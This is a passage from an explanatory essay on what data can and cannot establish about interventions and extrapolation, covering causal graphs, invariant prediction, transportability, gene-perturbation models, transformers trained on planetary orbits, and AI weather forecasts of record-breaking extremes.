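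Real mechanisms may not be drawn at random from a smooth distribution, so probability zero may not mean much in practice. But Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, proved a version of the theorem that doesn't depend on a probability distribution over systems. They showed that if an assumption is strong enough to let people infer counterfactuals from experiments in general, no statistical test could verify it. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) extends the theorem to models whose variables summarise many smaller ones, so describing a system more coarsely doesn't avoid the problem.

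Making a neural network larger does not settle the effect of an intervention, because it adds models that fit the records without ruling out the wrong ones. A large enough network can approximate any function, so it could presumably represent the true mechanism. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) proves that any structural causal model can be matched on all three levels by one whose functions are neural networks. It also proves that the hierarchy theorem still holds for these models. The networks that can represent the copying machine can also represent the hidden-coin machine, and both versions fit the records perfectly.

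Training might still favour one of the candidates because of the learning method's *inductive bias*, its tendency to settle on certain kinds of function when the data allow several. A bias towards simple functions would not separate the two machines, though it can help with many other problems, because their equations are equally simple. If training did favour one machine, the records could not show whether that preference was right. Changing the training objective does not help either because, as Pearl points out, a system that only optimises some property of the observed data remains at the level of association, however sophisticated that property is.

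In a small experiment reported in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures of three handwritten digits in which ink colour was correlated with digit size. The networks made no errors on held-out pictures. When the researchers edited one digit at a time, the networks' answers differed from labels based on the digits' shapes in 26 percent of cases, the same rate at which labels based on the ink differed from the shape labels. More pictures of the original kind would not have revealed this disagreement, because they never showed the combinations that the edits created.

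*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* (Thomas, 2025) uses the same reasoning against the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which proposes that large networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow. The argument succeeds against the expectation that such a model could answer every question about interventions. It gives no reason to doubt the convergence itself, since many networks could learn all the same statistics without those statistics determining the effects of actions.

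### Experiments and causal graphs

The theorem concerns what data can establish without further assumptions, so it doesn't rule out causal inference. The most direct remedy is an experiment. If we force X on for 50 rounds, we can expect Y to be on about 40 times in the copying machine and about 25 times in the hidden-coin machine. A randomised drug trial applies the same idea by replacing the doctors' choices with a coin flip, which breaks the link between treatment and blood pressure.

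Researchers can also choose experiments that separate models. Khanzadeh and colleagues start with all the candidate models that fit the observations, carry out an intervention for which the candidates predict different results, discard those that predicted wrongly, and repeat. When no allowed intervention separates the remaining candidates, they must all agree with the true system on every allowed intervention, provided that the true system was among the original candidates. With their digit classifiers, the procedure took an average of 13.6 edits per picture. But when some networks worked in a way that none of the candidates described, the guarantees could be worthless, and 20 further random interventions exposed only 69 percent of these cases.

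If nobody can experiment, the analyst needs assumptions about the causes. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, treat this need for assumptions beyond association as a defining feature of the field. Pearl's approach is to draw a *causal graph*, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. In the drug example, the graph would show that doctors choose the treatment on the basis of blood pressure, z, and nothing else that is related to survival. The analyst can then compare treated and untreated patients with the same blood pressure, and average the results over the whole population:

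$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z)$$

In the records, all treated patients with high blood pressure survived, as did 1.6 percent of treated patients without it. High blood pressure affects 23.75 percent of the population, so the formula gives 1 × 0.2375 + 0.016 × 0.7625, or 25 percent, which is the true survival rate if everyone takes the drug. The hospital's records contained enough information to calculate this rate, but only someone who knew how the doctors made their decisions would know to use this formula. Pearl notes that for some graphs, no pattern in the data could contradict the assumptions, so researchers have to defend them using knowledge of the subject.

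Xia and colleagues showed how to use such a graph with neural networks. Their method trains two networks that follow the graph and fit the data, one to make the effect of the intervention as large as possible and the other to make it as small as possible. The graph and data determine the effect if and only if both networks give the same value.

For the two lights, suppose the graph allows X to affect Y and also allows a hidden cause of both. X was on in half of the rounds, and Y was on in 80 percent of those, so these rounds contribute 0.4 to the probability that Y is on under do(X = 1). The other half could contribute anything from 0 to 0.5, because the records don't show what Y would have done if someone had forced X on. The probability could therefore be anything from 0.4 to 0.9, and the two networks would end up near these limits. If the graph instead rules out a hidden cause, both networks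 give 0.8.

### The accelerator and the Phillips curve

Economists met this problem early, because they can rarely run experiments and governments want advice about policies. Bareinboim and colleagues trace the idea of representing an intervention by altering an equation to a 1943 paper by the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo. In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944), Haavelmo gave the example of a driver who tests a car on a flat, dry road and finds a very accurate relation between the position of the accelerator and the car's top speed. The driver could use that relation to drive at a chosen speed under the same conditions, but would learn nothing from it about how the engine works. The relation might also fail if the road or some part of the car changed. Haavelmo said that such a relation has little *autonomy*, a property much like Woodward's invariance, and that the laws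 governing the engine's parts have more.

Robert Lucas turned this point against the large economic models of his time in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). One of his examples was the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Suppose that firms produce more than usual only when inflation surprises them:

$$y = \beta\,(\pi - \pi^e)$$

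Here y is output above its normal level, π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation that people expect. If inflation has varied randomly around 2 percent for years, people expect 2 percent, and an economist who plots output against inflation finds a reliable slope of β. From that slope, a government might conclude that raising inflation to 6 percent would raise output by 4β, but the gain disappears once people notice the new policy and expect 6 percent.

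Lucas accepted that the models could be useful for short-term forecasts, but he objected to using them to compare policies, because people's behaviour depends on the policy. An economist whose causal graph correctly showed that inflation affects output, but who treated expectations as fixed, would give the government the same bad advice. The do-operator leaves every function unchanged except the one for the intervened variable, so it gives the right answer only if those functions stay the same under the real intervention.

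### Invariance across environments

Researchers can also use Haavelmo's idea, that causal relations tend to survive changes, to look for causes by checking which relations have survived. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turned this into a statistical method. It needs data from several environments, such as ordinary conditions and conditions in which something has disturbed the system, but the analyst doesn't have to know what the disturbance was. For every set of possible causes, the method tests whether the relation between that set and the outcome is the same in all environments. It then reports only the variables that belong to every set that passes.

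Suppose that in a second environment someone forces X on in half of the rounds, without the analyst's knowledge. In the copying machine, Y is now on in 65 percent of rounds instead of 50, so the empty set fails. Y is still on in 80 percent of the rounds in which X is on, so the set containing X passes, and the method identifies X as a cause. In the hidden-coin machine, Y is still on in 50 percent of rounds overall, so the empty set passes. But the share of rounds with X on in which Y is also on falls from 80 to 60 percent, so the set containing X fails and the method correctly identifies no cause.

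The method is guaranteed to name a false cause at most, say, 5 percent of the time, but only under certain assumptions. The main ones are that nothing has interfered with the outcome directly and that no hidden variable influences both the outcome and its supposed causes. The hidden-coin machine violates the second assumption, so a different disturbance could lead the method to a false conclusion. If someone replaced the hidden coin with one that comes up 1 on 90 percent of rounds, Y would be on more often but its relation to X would not change, and the method would wrongly name X as a cause. A relation may have survived every change so far only because of the particular changes that happened.

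Peters and colleagues tested their method on yeast, using measurements of the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 normal samples and in 1,479 strains that each had one gene deleted. The method predicted which other genes a deletion would affect without using data from that deletion. They counted a prediction as correct if the deletion pushed the other gene's activity into the top or bottom 1 percent of its normal range, which happens for about 9 percent of random pairs. Of the eight predictions they could check, six were correct, compared with at most two of the top eight from each rival method.

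This is good evidence that invariance carries causal information, though it comes from very few predictions. There were about 9 million pairs to choose from, and hundreds of thousands met the criterion, so the method was accurate mainly because it predicted so few of them. With a looser requirement for model fit, it made 21 predictions, nine of them correct. The yeast data are also unusual in that they allow such predictions to be checked. In *Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016), other statisticians noted that analysts usually have trouble validating causal discoveries on the data at hand, and so don't know whether to trust them.

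### Taking a result to another city

Even a perfect experiment establishes an effect only in the population studied. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, ask when researchers can transfer the result to a population they can observe but not experiment on, a problem they call *transportability*. Their main example is a trial in Los Angeles whose results officials want to apply in New York, where people are older on average.

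Suppose the treatment raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in people under 50 and by 30 points in people over 50. If half of the people in Los Angeles are over 50, the average effect there is 20 points. If three quarters of New Yorkers are, the average effect in New York should be 25 points. The general formula takes the age-specific effects from the trial and the age distribution P\* from New York:

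$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z)$$

Now suppose the researchers recorded language skills, z, instead of age. Language skills have no effect on recovery, but they tend to increase with age and differ between the two cities. If the cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers learn languages earlier, the effect is the same in both cities, and the formula would introduce an error. If New Yorkers are older, officials need to make an adjustment. The recorded data can be identical in the two cases, so officials have to know why the cities differ.

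Pearl and Bareinboim handle this by marking the causal graph to show which mechanisms might differ between the two places. Leaving a variable unmarked is a substantive assumption that the same mechanism determines it in both. An effect is transportable if the rules of Pearl's calculus allow us to rewrite it so that every part that might differ can be measured in the new place without an experiment. If every mechanism might differ, the trial in Los Angeles doesn't help us estimate the effect in the new place. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a procedure that determines whether an effect is transportable for any such graph.

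In a 2019 review of *The Book of Why*, Pearl's popular book with Dana Mackenzie, the statistician Andrew Gelman objected to the claim that such problems had seemed hopeless before, because statisticians already had regressions with interactions, poststratification (reweighting results to match a population) and multilevel models. He has a point, since the formula for New York is a form of reweighting, and Pearl and Bareinboim themselves trace it back about a century. They add a way to tell when reweighting is correct. In the language example, reweighting by habit could make the estimate worse.

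### Predicting what happens when a gene changes

Biologists can now test models this way on a large scale. They can use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn a chosen gene up or down, then sequence the RNA in single cells to see how thousands of other genes respond. No laboratory can try every combination of genes, so a model that predicted the results would be valuable. Several groups have trained large neural networks on measurements of many cells, mostly unaltered ones, hoping the networks would learn how genes regulate one another.

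Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five of these foundation models and two other deep learning models with very simple methods. One test used an experiment in which biologists had increased the activity of 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The models had to predict the effects of pairs they had not seen. The simple method added the two genes' individual effects, so it could not predict any interaction between them, although the data contained about 5,000 interactions. All the deep learning models had substantially larger errors than this simple method.

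The other test was to predict the effect of altering a gene that had not been altered in the training data. The preprint *Deep learning-based predictions of gene perturbation effects* reports that the deep learning models did no better than predicting the average effect of all the alterations in the training data. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues suspected this was partly because the networks were first trained on observational data. In support of this, a simple linear model did better than all the others when its initial training data came from a different set of gene alterations.

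One would expect this result from the hierarchy theorem, but it is weak evidence that the theorem explains the failure. The researchers fine-tuned the foundation models on real alterations before the test, so the models had more than observations to learn from. They may have failed because there were too few alterations or because single-cell measurements are noisy. The results do show that a large amount of observational data was not a good substitute for a modest amount of interventional data.

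Developers of such models have largely accepted the criticism of the earlier ones. Valence Labs' *TxPert*, which uses known biochemical relationships between genes, acknowledges that deep models have often done worse than simple baselines, and sometimes worse than untrained ones. The dispute has shifted to how to measure success. *PerturBench* (2024) objected that the critical studies relied on mean squared error, which may miss important aspects of a model's performance. In October 2025, Henry Miller and colleagues argued that common measures were poorly calibrated, and that deep learning models beat uninformative baselines on better measures.

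Choosing a measure is difficult. According to slides from a November 2025 EMBL workshop where Ahlmann-Eltze and Huber presented their side, noise can swamp the signal if a measure includes all genes, while a measure that includes only the most affected genes has no negative examples. One suggestion in the slides is to predict outcomes that biologists care about directly, such as whether cells multiply. By the end of 2025, simple methods no longer did best on every measure, but nobody had shown that deep learning models could reliably predict the effects of new interventions on genes.

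### Models that have seen interventions

Pearl wrote in 2018 that no learning machine could answer a question about an intervention it had not encountered, such as "What if we ban cigarettes?" Language models now answer such questions readily. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because their training text contains many reports of clinical trials, policy changes and repairs, along with explanations by people who understood the causes. The text is observational data about which words follow which, but it also contains interventional information about cigarettes and cancer, which a table of smokers and their illnesses would not.

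Text can supply the result of an experiment that somebody has done, or the theory needed to work it out. It cannot supply the effect of altering a gene if no one has altered it and no one understands what it does. Records of actions can also mislead. In the drug example, the hospital's files recorded thousands of decisions to give or withhold the drug, yet a model trained to predict survival from those decisions would make the drug appear to save lives. A recorded action is as good as an experiment only if the choice was unrelated to the other causes of the outcome, or if the record includes whatever the choice depended on.

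Systems that act can avoid this problem by experimenting, and Pearl accepts that they gain interventional knowledge this way. They may even learn how to experiment from recordings of others' experiments. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained agents only to imitate an expert who experimented on small causal systems. When the agents later faced new systems, they ran their own experiments and used the results to exploit causal links that had never appeared in the recordings.

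Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) that some agents must have causal knowledge. They consider an agent that must choose well under many different interventions, each of which changes one or more variables in its environment. If the agent makes the best choice after every intervention, then for almost all environments, an outsider could work out the causal graph and its probabilities from the agent's choices alone. If its choices are only nearly the best, the outsider could work out an approximate version.

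The two lights give a simplified picture of the proof. We tell the agent that someone will force X on, and offer it a choice between one dollar if Y comes on and a guaranteed sum of money. If the agent knows the copying machine, it will prefer the bet until the guaranteed sum reaches 80 cents. If it knows the hidden-coin machine, it will switch at 50 cents. The sum at which it switches reveals the probability it assigns to Y coming on under the intervention. Richens and Everitt vary the mixture of interventions rather than a sum of money, but they use the switching points in a similar way.

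The theorem does not show that any existing system has such a model. It applies to agents that cope with a very wide range of changes, and its main version assumes that the agent's decision affects only its reward, not the rest of the environment. It also concerns what an outsider could infer from the agent's behaviour, not whether a causal model can be found in the network's activations. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Everitt and two colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption about decisions for environments that the agent can observe completely. It proves that an agent must have learned to predict the effects of its actions if it reliably achieves goals requiring many steps, and that longer goals require more accurate predictions. An agent that pursues only immediate goals need not have learned any such model.

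## What must a model contain to extrapolate beyond its data?

Recorded data can leave the effect of an intervention undetermined, and they also don't determine the correct output for an input that nobody has recorded. A trained model still produces an output for that input, but whether it is correct depends on the assumptions built into the model or its training method.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

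Suppose a machine has a dial with four settings, A to D, and a light that is on or off at each setting. We have tried A, B and C, and the light was on every time. Two rules fit these data, one with the light on at D and one with it off. A learner that predicts "on" at D, because the light has always been on, is right under one rule and wrong under the other. The same is true of a learner that predicts "off". If all rules are equally likely, neither learner does better than a coin flip.

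David Wolpert proved a general version of this, usually called the *no-free-lunch theorem*, in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). Averaged over all possible functions, no learning method does better than any other on inputs outside its training data. Learning works in practice because the functions we meet are not a random draw from all possible ones. Vafa, Chang and colleagues note in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) that every method is better for some collection of functions, namely those it tends to learn from limited data. That tendency is the method's inductive bias, and the method extrapolates well when that bias suits the system that produced the data.

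Many neural networks use ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose we fit such a network to y = x² for values of x between −2 and 2. One function that it could represent is

$$f(x) = 4 - 3.9\,(x+2) + 0.2\sum_{k}\max(0,\;x-k)$$

where k runs from −1.9 to 1.9 in steps of 0.1. Each term in the sum is zero until x reaches k and then rises in a straight line. The whole curve therefore bends a little at each k and is straight in between. Inside the interval it is never wrong by more than 0.0025. After the last bend, at 1.9, it continues with a slope of 3.9 for ever.

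| x | x² | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 2.4025 | 2.405 |
| 3 | 9 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 25 | 15.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 35.2 |

Training would probably put the bends elsewhere, and a few might fall outside the interval. But a ReLU network of any depth has a finite number of bends, so its curve is always a straight line beyond the outermost bend on each side. More data from the same interval would hardly help. Even with perfect data and more and more bends inside the interval, the line on the right would approach the tangent at x = 2, which reaches only 36 at x = 10.

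A method that fits parabolas would get 100 from any three points, but it isn't better in general. An object dropped in a vacuum falls a distance proportional to the square of the time. In air it approaches a steady speed, and the graph of distance against time becomes a straight line. Slightly noisy measurements from the start of the fall would not show which way the graph continues. Someone who understands gravity and air resistance could work that out just from knowing whether there is any air.

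### A transformer trained on planetary orbits

In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, which was enough to predict where planets would be. Later in the century Newton derived the ellipses from laws of motion and gravitation that also applied to much besides orbits. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that had learned to predict orbits would have an inductive bias towards Newton's laws.

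They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions of all the bodies at regular intervals. After they sorted the coordinates into 7,000 bins, this gave 20 billion tokens. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next token. On solar systems it had not seen, its predicted positions had an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation in a quantity that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect.)

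They then fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on each planet. For our own solar system, they gave it the correct force at 1 percent of the points, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. To find out what law its predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. The right answer was

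$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and star, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Neither makes any physical sense. When a simple model received the true masses, positions and velocities as inputs, it predicted the forces well, and the same search recovered Newton's law from its predictions.

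That comparison somewhat favours the simple model, because a light planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a heavy star. Nobody could work out the mass, and therefore the force, from the positions alone. In the test of the force's strength, Vafa and colleagues addressed this by adding two labelled points from every test orbit to the fine-tuning data, so that the network mainly had to learn how the force changes with distance. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, but its predictions implied a force proportional to m₁/eʳ, still far from the right law.

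### The inductive bias probe

A network might do badly on force but well on other quantities, so Vafa and colleagues designed a more general test, the *inductive bias probe*. It tests how a network generalises after fine-tuning on small, artificial datasets, and doesn't read activations as the word "probe" might suggest.

The test needs a candidate description of the system's *state*, which determines what can happen next. In the simplest case, an agent moves along a line with five positions, and the network receives only the agent's moves (left, right or stay). Starting from position 1, "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2, so they lead to the same state. The researchers give each state a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the network on 100 labelled examples, and record its outputs for other sequences. They do this with 100 different sets of labels.

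If the network generalises from the state, it should give the same answer to two sequences that lead to the same state. It should also often give different answers to sequences that lead to different states. Writing φ(x) for the state that sequence x leads to and m(x) for the network's answer, the two measures are

$$\text{Respecting state} = P\big(m(x)=m(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{Distinguishing state} = 1 - P\big(m(x)=m(x') \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big)$$

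Both are needed, because a network that always answered 0 would respect state perfectly. Vafa and colleagues rescale the results so that a score of 1 is perfect and a score of 0 is no better than an uninformative model's.

They ran the test on the line and on Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing tiles on an 8 × 8 board. In Othello, the state is the position of every tile, but the network's input is only the list of moves. The table includes an LSTM, an older design that processes a sequence one step at a time and updates a running summary. "Untrained" networks started fine-tuning from random parameters.

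| Network | Line: respecting | Line: distinguishing | Othello: respecting | Othello: distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The trained networks' top predictions were legal moves about 90 percent of the time in Othello and always in the line task. Yet training on 20 million Othello games made the transformer no better at respecting the state of the board, and worse at telling boards apart.

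A likely reason is that predicting legal moves doesn't require knowing the whole board. Two different boards can allow exactly the same moves, and all the networks were more likely to treat such boards alike than boards with different legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often put tiles in the wrong places but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. The networks had learned a coarser description that was good enough for the training task but less useful for others, such as judging which player has more tiles. Networks that scored better on the probe also tended to learn these other tasks better.

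Orbits need a different version of the test because their states vary continuously. Vafa and colleagues measured how close the network's answers to two inputs were, averaged over all the fine-tuning datasets D:

$$I(x,x') = -\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[(m_D(x)-m_D(x'))^2\big]$$

They computed the same quantity for an *oracle*, a simple model that receives the true masses, relative positions and velocities. If the network generalised from the Newtonian state, inputs that were close for the oracle would also be close for the network. But the network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

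A low score doesn't prove that a network's activations contain no information about the state. Other researchers have decoded Othello boards from the activations of similar networks, and fine-tuning may have failed to use the information that was there. Vafa and colleagues note that many different quantities can be decoded from the same activations, so finding one doesn't show that the network relies on it. Their result is still evidence of poor extrapolation, because whatever the orbit network had learned about gravity didn't carry over to a task that needed only one line of Newtonian physics.

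### Kepler or Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to three features of the design and found that changing them made a transformer's activations look much more Newtonian.

One problem was the 7,000 bins. Each bin starts training with its own random list of numbers, so neighbouring positions are initially as unrelated in the network as distant ones. Liu and colleagues could recover a bin's true coordinate from the original network's learned numbers with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network with such a poor map of space would have trouble computing the distances that gravity depends on.

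Replacing the bins with continuous coordinates caused another problem. When a network predicts many steps ahead, it uses its own earlier predictions as inputs, so small errors build up. Simulated planets often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the network to cope with imperfect inputs, and it then predicted better than networks that used bins.

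The remaining change concerned the context, the number of past positions that the network can use. In Newtonian mechanics, two positions a short time apart are enough to predict the next one:

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\,\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + \vec a_t\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms give the point the planet would reach if it kept going in a straight line. The last term is the bend in its path due to gravity, where a is the acceleration and Δt the time step. Liu and colleagues trained networks with different contexts and used linear probes to look in the activations for forces and for the parameters of the ellipse that the planet follows.

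| Context | Force (R²) | Ellipse parameters (R²) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 0.999 | about 0.9 | higher |
| 100 steps | about 0.9 | 0.998 | lower |

A network with a long context seems to fit an ellipse to the planet's positions and continue along it, as Kepler might have done. A network with a context of only two steps has too little data to fit an ellipse reliably, and it encodes the force instead. The Keplerian network predicts better because it can average out noise over 100 positions, so someone who chose between the two by test error would pick the one whose activations are less Newtonian.

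This is good evidence that modest changes to a network's inductive bias can change what it learns from the same kind of data. It is weaker evidence that the two-step network uses Newton's law. If we rearrange the formula above, the acceleration is approximately a weighted sum of three positions:

$$\vec a_t \approx \frac{\vec r_{t+1} - 2\,\vec r_t + \vec r_{t-1}}{\Delta t^2}$$

A linear probe could read the force fairly well from a network whose activations encode the two positions it received and the one it is about to predict, even if the network never computed force to reach its answer. Liu and colleagues did not report changing the supposed force in the activations to see whether the predicted position moved by the right amount.

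They also didn't test the networks on a new kind of system. Every simulated planet orbited a sun of the same mass, with no second large body to disturb its orbit. A Keplerian network would presumably fail on disturbed orbits, since they aren't exact ellipses. Such disturbances in Uranus's orbit led astronomers to Neptune. Liu and colleagues expect a Newtonian network to handle situations unlike its training data, but they call this speculation. Its success may depend on how general its learned rule is, since a rule for the acceleration around one particular sun would be wrong around a sun twice as heavy.

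### Symmetries and conservation laws

Limiting the context to two steps builds in the assumption that the future depends only on the very recent past. Researchers can build in other assumptions from physics, which differ a lot in how far they let a model extrapolate beyond its data.

A symmetry is a change that leaves some property or law the same. If we know that a curve has the same value at x and −x, measurements between 0 and 2 also give us the values between −2 and 0, but not the value at 10. If instead we know that doubling x always multiplies y by four, one measurement at x = 5 gives us the value at 10. Rotating a whole solar system likewise doesn't change the strength of the forces in it. A network with this symmetry built in would need training data for each orbit in only one orientation, but would still have to learn how gravity weakens with distance.

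Conservation laws also rule out many wrong predictions, but they don't determine the right one. A planet's angular momentum stays constant under any force that points straight at the sun, whether the force falls with the square of the distance or with the cube. A network that conserved angular momentum could therefore still have the wrong law of gravity. Researchers can build in more of the theory, which leaves the network less to learn from data. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Lemos and colleagues built Newton's laws of motion into a network and recovered his law of gravitation from orbital data.

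### Storms stronger than any in training

Weather forecasting is a consequential test of whether models can extrapolate. For more than half a century, forecasters have used large computers to solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere. Since 2022, neural networks trained on decades of past weather have matched or beaten these physics-based models on most average scores. One network, GraphCast, did better than the leading physics-based model on 90 percent of 1,380 targets, according to a review by Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*. But the most destructive storms, unlike average days, are poorly represented in the training data.

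*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network can learn about very strong storms from weaker ones. The researchers trained FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, on ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Lower air pressure at a storm's centre means a stronger storm, so they deleted every moment at which the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all storms of Category 3 and above on the scale of 1 to 5 used for tropical cyclones. For comparison, they trained other copies on all the data, and on a set that was missing a random quarter but kept the strong storms.

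They tested the networks on 20 Category 5 storms, whose central pressure fell below 970 hPa. Networks trained on strong storms forecast these fairly well, though somewhat too weak. Networks trained without strong storms hardly ever forecast a pressure below 980 hPa. When the researchers started a forecast from a storm that was already stronger than any in the training data, these networks predicted that it would weaken. Yet they scored about as well as the other networks on ordinary weather and cyclone paths, so the usual tests did not reveal the problem, as with the underspecified image classifiers.

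The training data for these networks already included low pressures, because Sun and colleagues had left in storms outside the tropics, which often have pressures below 970 hPa. But those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat released as moisture condenses in rising air. The wind and pressure patterns also differ. Whether a case is outside the training distribution therefore depends on the whole pattern and how it develops, not only on whether one number is within its previous range.

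The researchers also trained networks on data that left out strong storms from only one ocean region, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. These networks did much better on Category 5 storms in that region than the networks that had seen no strong tropical storms. For three of the 13 storms tested in the western Pacific, the network did about as well as one trained on all the data. The network seemed to have partly learned a symmetry, that strong cyclones work in much the same way in both oceans.

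In 2024, Dubai had about twice as much rain as the largest amount in the training data for its region, yet GraphCast and another AI model forecast it up to eight days ahead. The reason may be that the training data included similar events elsewhere. Messori and colleagues report that a later study gave this explanation.

Sun and colleagues checked whether the networks' failure came from breaking a physical rule. In a mature cyclone, the inward push of the pressure difference approximately balances the effects of the storm's rotation and the Earth's:

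$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{V^2}{r} + fV$$

Here V is the wind speed around the centre, r the distance from it, Z the height of a surface of constant pressure, g the strength of gravity and f a term for the Earth's rotation. Forecasts from all the networks broke this rule near the centre of the storm, even those from networks that had trained on strong storms and forecast them fairly well. Enforcing the rule might not have helped much, because it relates wind to pressure at one moment, and a weak cyclone can satisfy it as well as a strong one.

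The experiment used one rather old model and one type of storm. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from a similar test. The researchers removed the 96 storm records with the most extreme combinations of duration and intensity, including Hurricane Harvey, and then trained a model to generate rainstorms. Given the initial rainfall of each removed storm and an instruction to produce an extreme one, the model generated many storms in the range missing from its training data. Generating an extreme storm on request may be easier than forecasting when one will occur.

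### Record-breaking weather

A larger study, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026), compared forecasts of local records. It identified every case in 2018 and 2020 in which the temperature or wind at a point on a global grid broke the 1979–2017 record for that point and calendar month. In 2020 alone there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Most of the AI models tested were more accurate over all weather than the leading physics-based model, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, but the physics-based model was more accurate on the records at almost every forecast length.

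The AI models also predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts for each place had a soft upper limit. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

Two studies from October 2026 dispute this conclusion. The AI models in Zhang's comparison were trained to minimise squared error, so their best possible forecast was the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose that, given everything anyone could know today, tomorrow's temperature follows a bell curve with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. A perfect forecaster of the mean predicts 38 °C. On days that turn out hotter than 40 °C, this forecast is too low by 3.1 °C on average, and on days hotter than 42 °C, by 4.7 °C. The error grows as the event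 becomes more extreme, even though the forecaster has no trouble extrapolating. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) therefore argue that a growing error is not evidence of a ceiling. Zhang and colleagues had tried to guard against this kind of selection by also looking at cases where the forecast itself broke the record, and the physics-based model still did better.

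The newer studies avoid the problem by comparing *ensembles*, sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, examined heat records in 2022. Between 39 and 45 percent of the records were hotter than every forecast in the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 percent for Google's WeatherNext 2. The gap was partly because the physics-based ensemble covered too narrow a range. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's figure to between 9 and 16 percent, but WeatherNext 2 still gave better probabilities for records.

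These rankings depend on which data the researchers treat as truth. ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records for 2022 and the European Centre's operational analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. The AI models had a clear advantage when Wessel and colleagues used the operational analysis, and a much less consistent one when they used ERA5. Measurements from 5,778 weather stations supported the AI models' advantage, although about half of the station records were hotter than every forecast in those models' ensembles.

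Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with the physics-based one, mainly using ERA5. All four did better on heat and cold records, but the results for wind were mixed. For heat, their advantage grew at levels further above the old record. At the most extreme level, however, the data contained only 28 record events, and most of the advantage came from fewer false alarms. In those 28 events, WeatherNext 2's errors were about 18 percent larger than the physics-based ensemble's.

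Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that the network behind WeatherNext 2 forecast a cyclone's path better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90 percent of 41 storms in 2025. But it tended to underestimate the strongest winds. The cause may be the training data, since ERA5 also underestimates the peak winds of cyclones.

Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 peer-reviewed papers in November 2026 and concluded that physics-based models still forecast record-breaking events better than AI models do. They left out preprints, and almost all the evaluations of records they covered used AI models that predict an average. The newer studies of heat are a fairer comparison and good evidence that AI ensembles now forecast heat records better than physics-based models do. The review's conclusion still seems to hold for peak winds.

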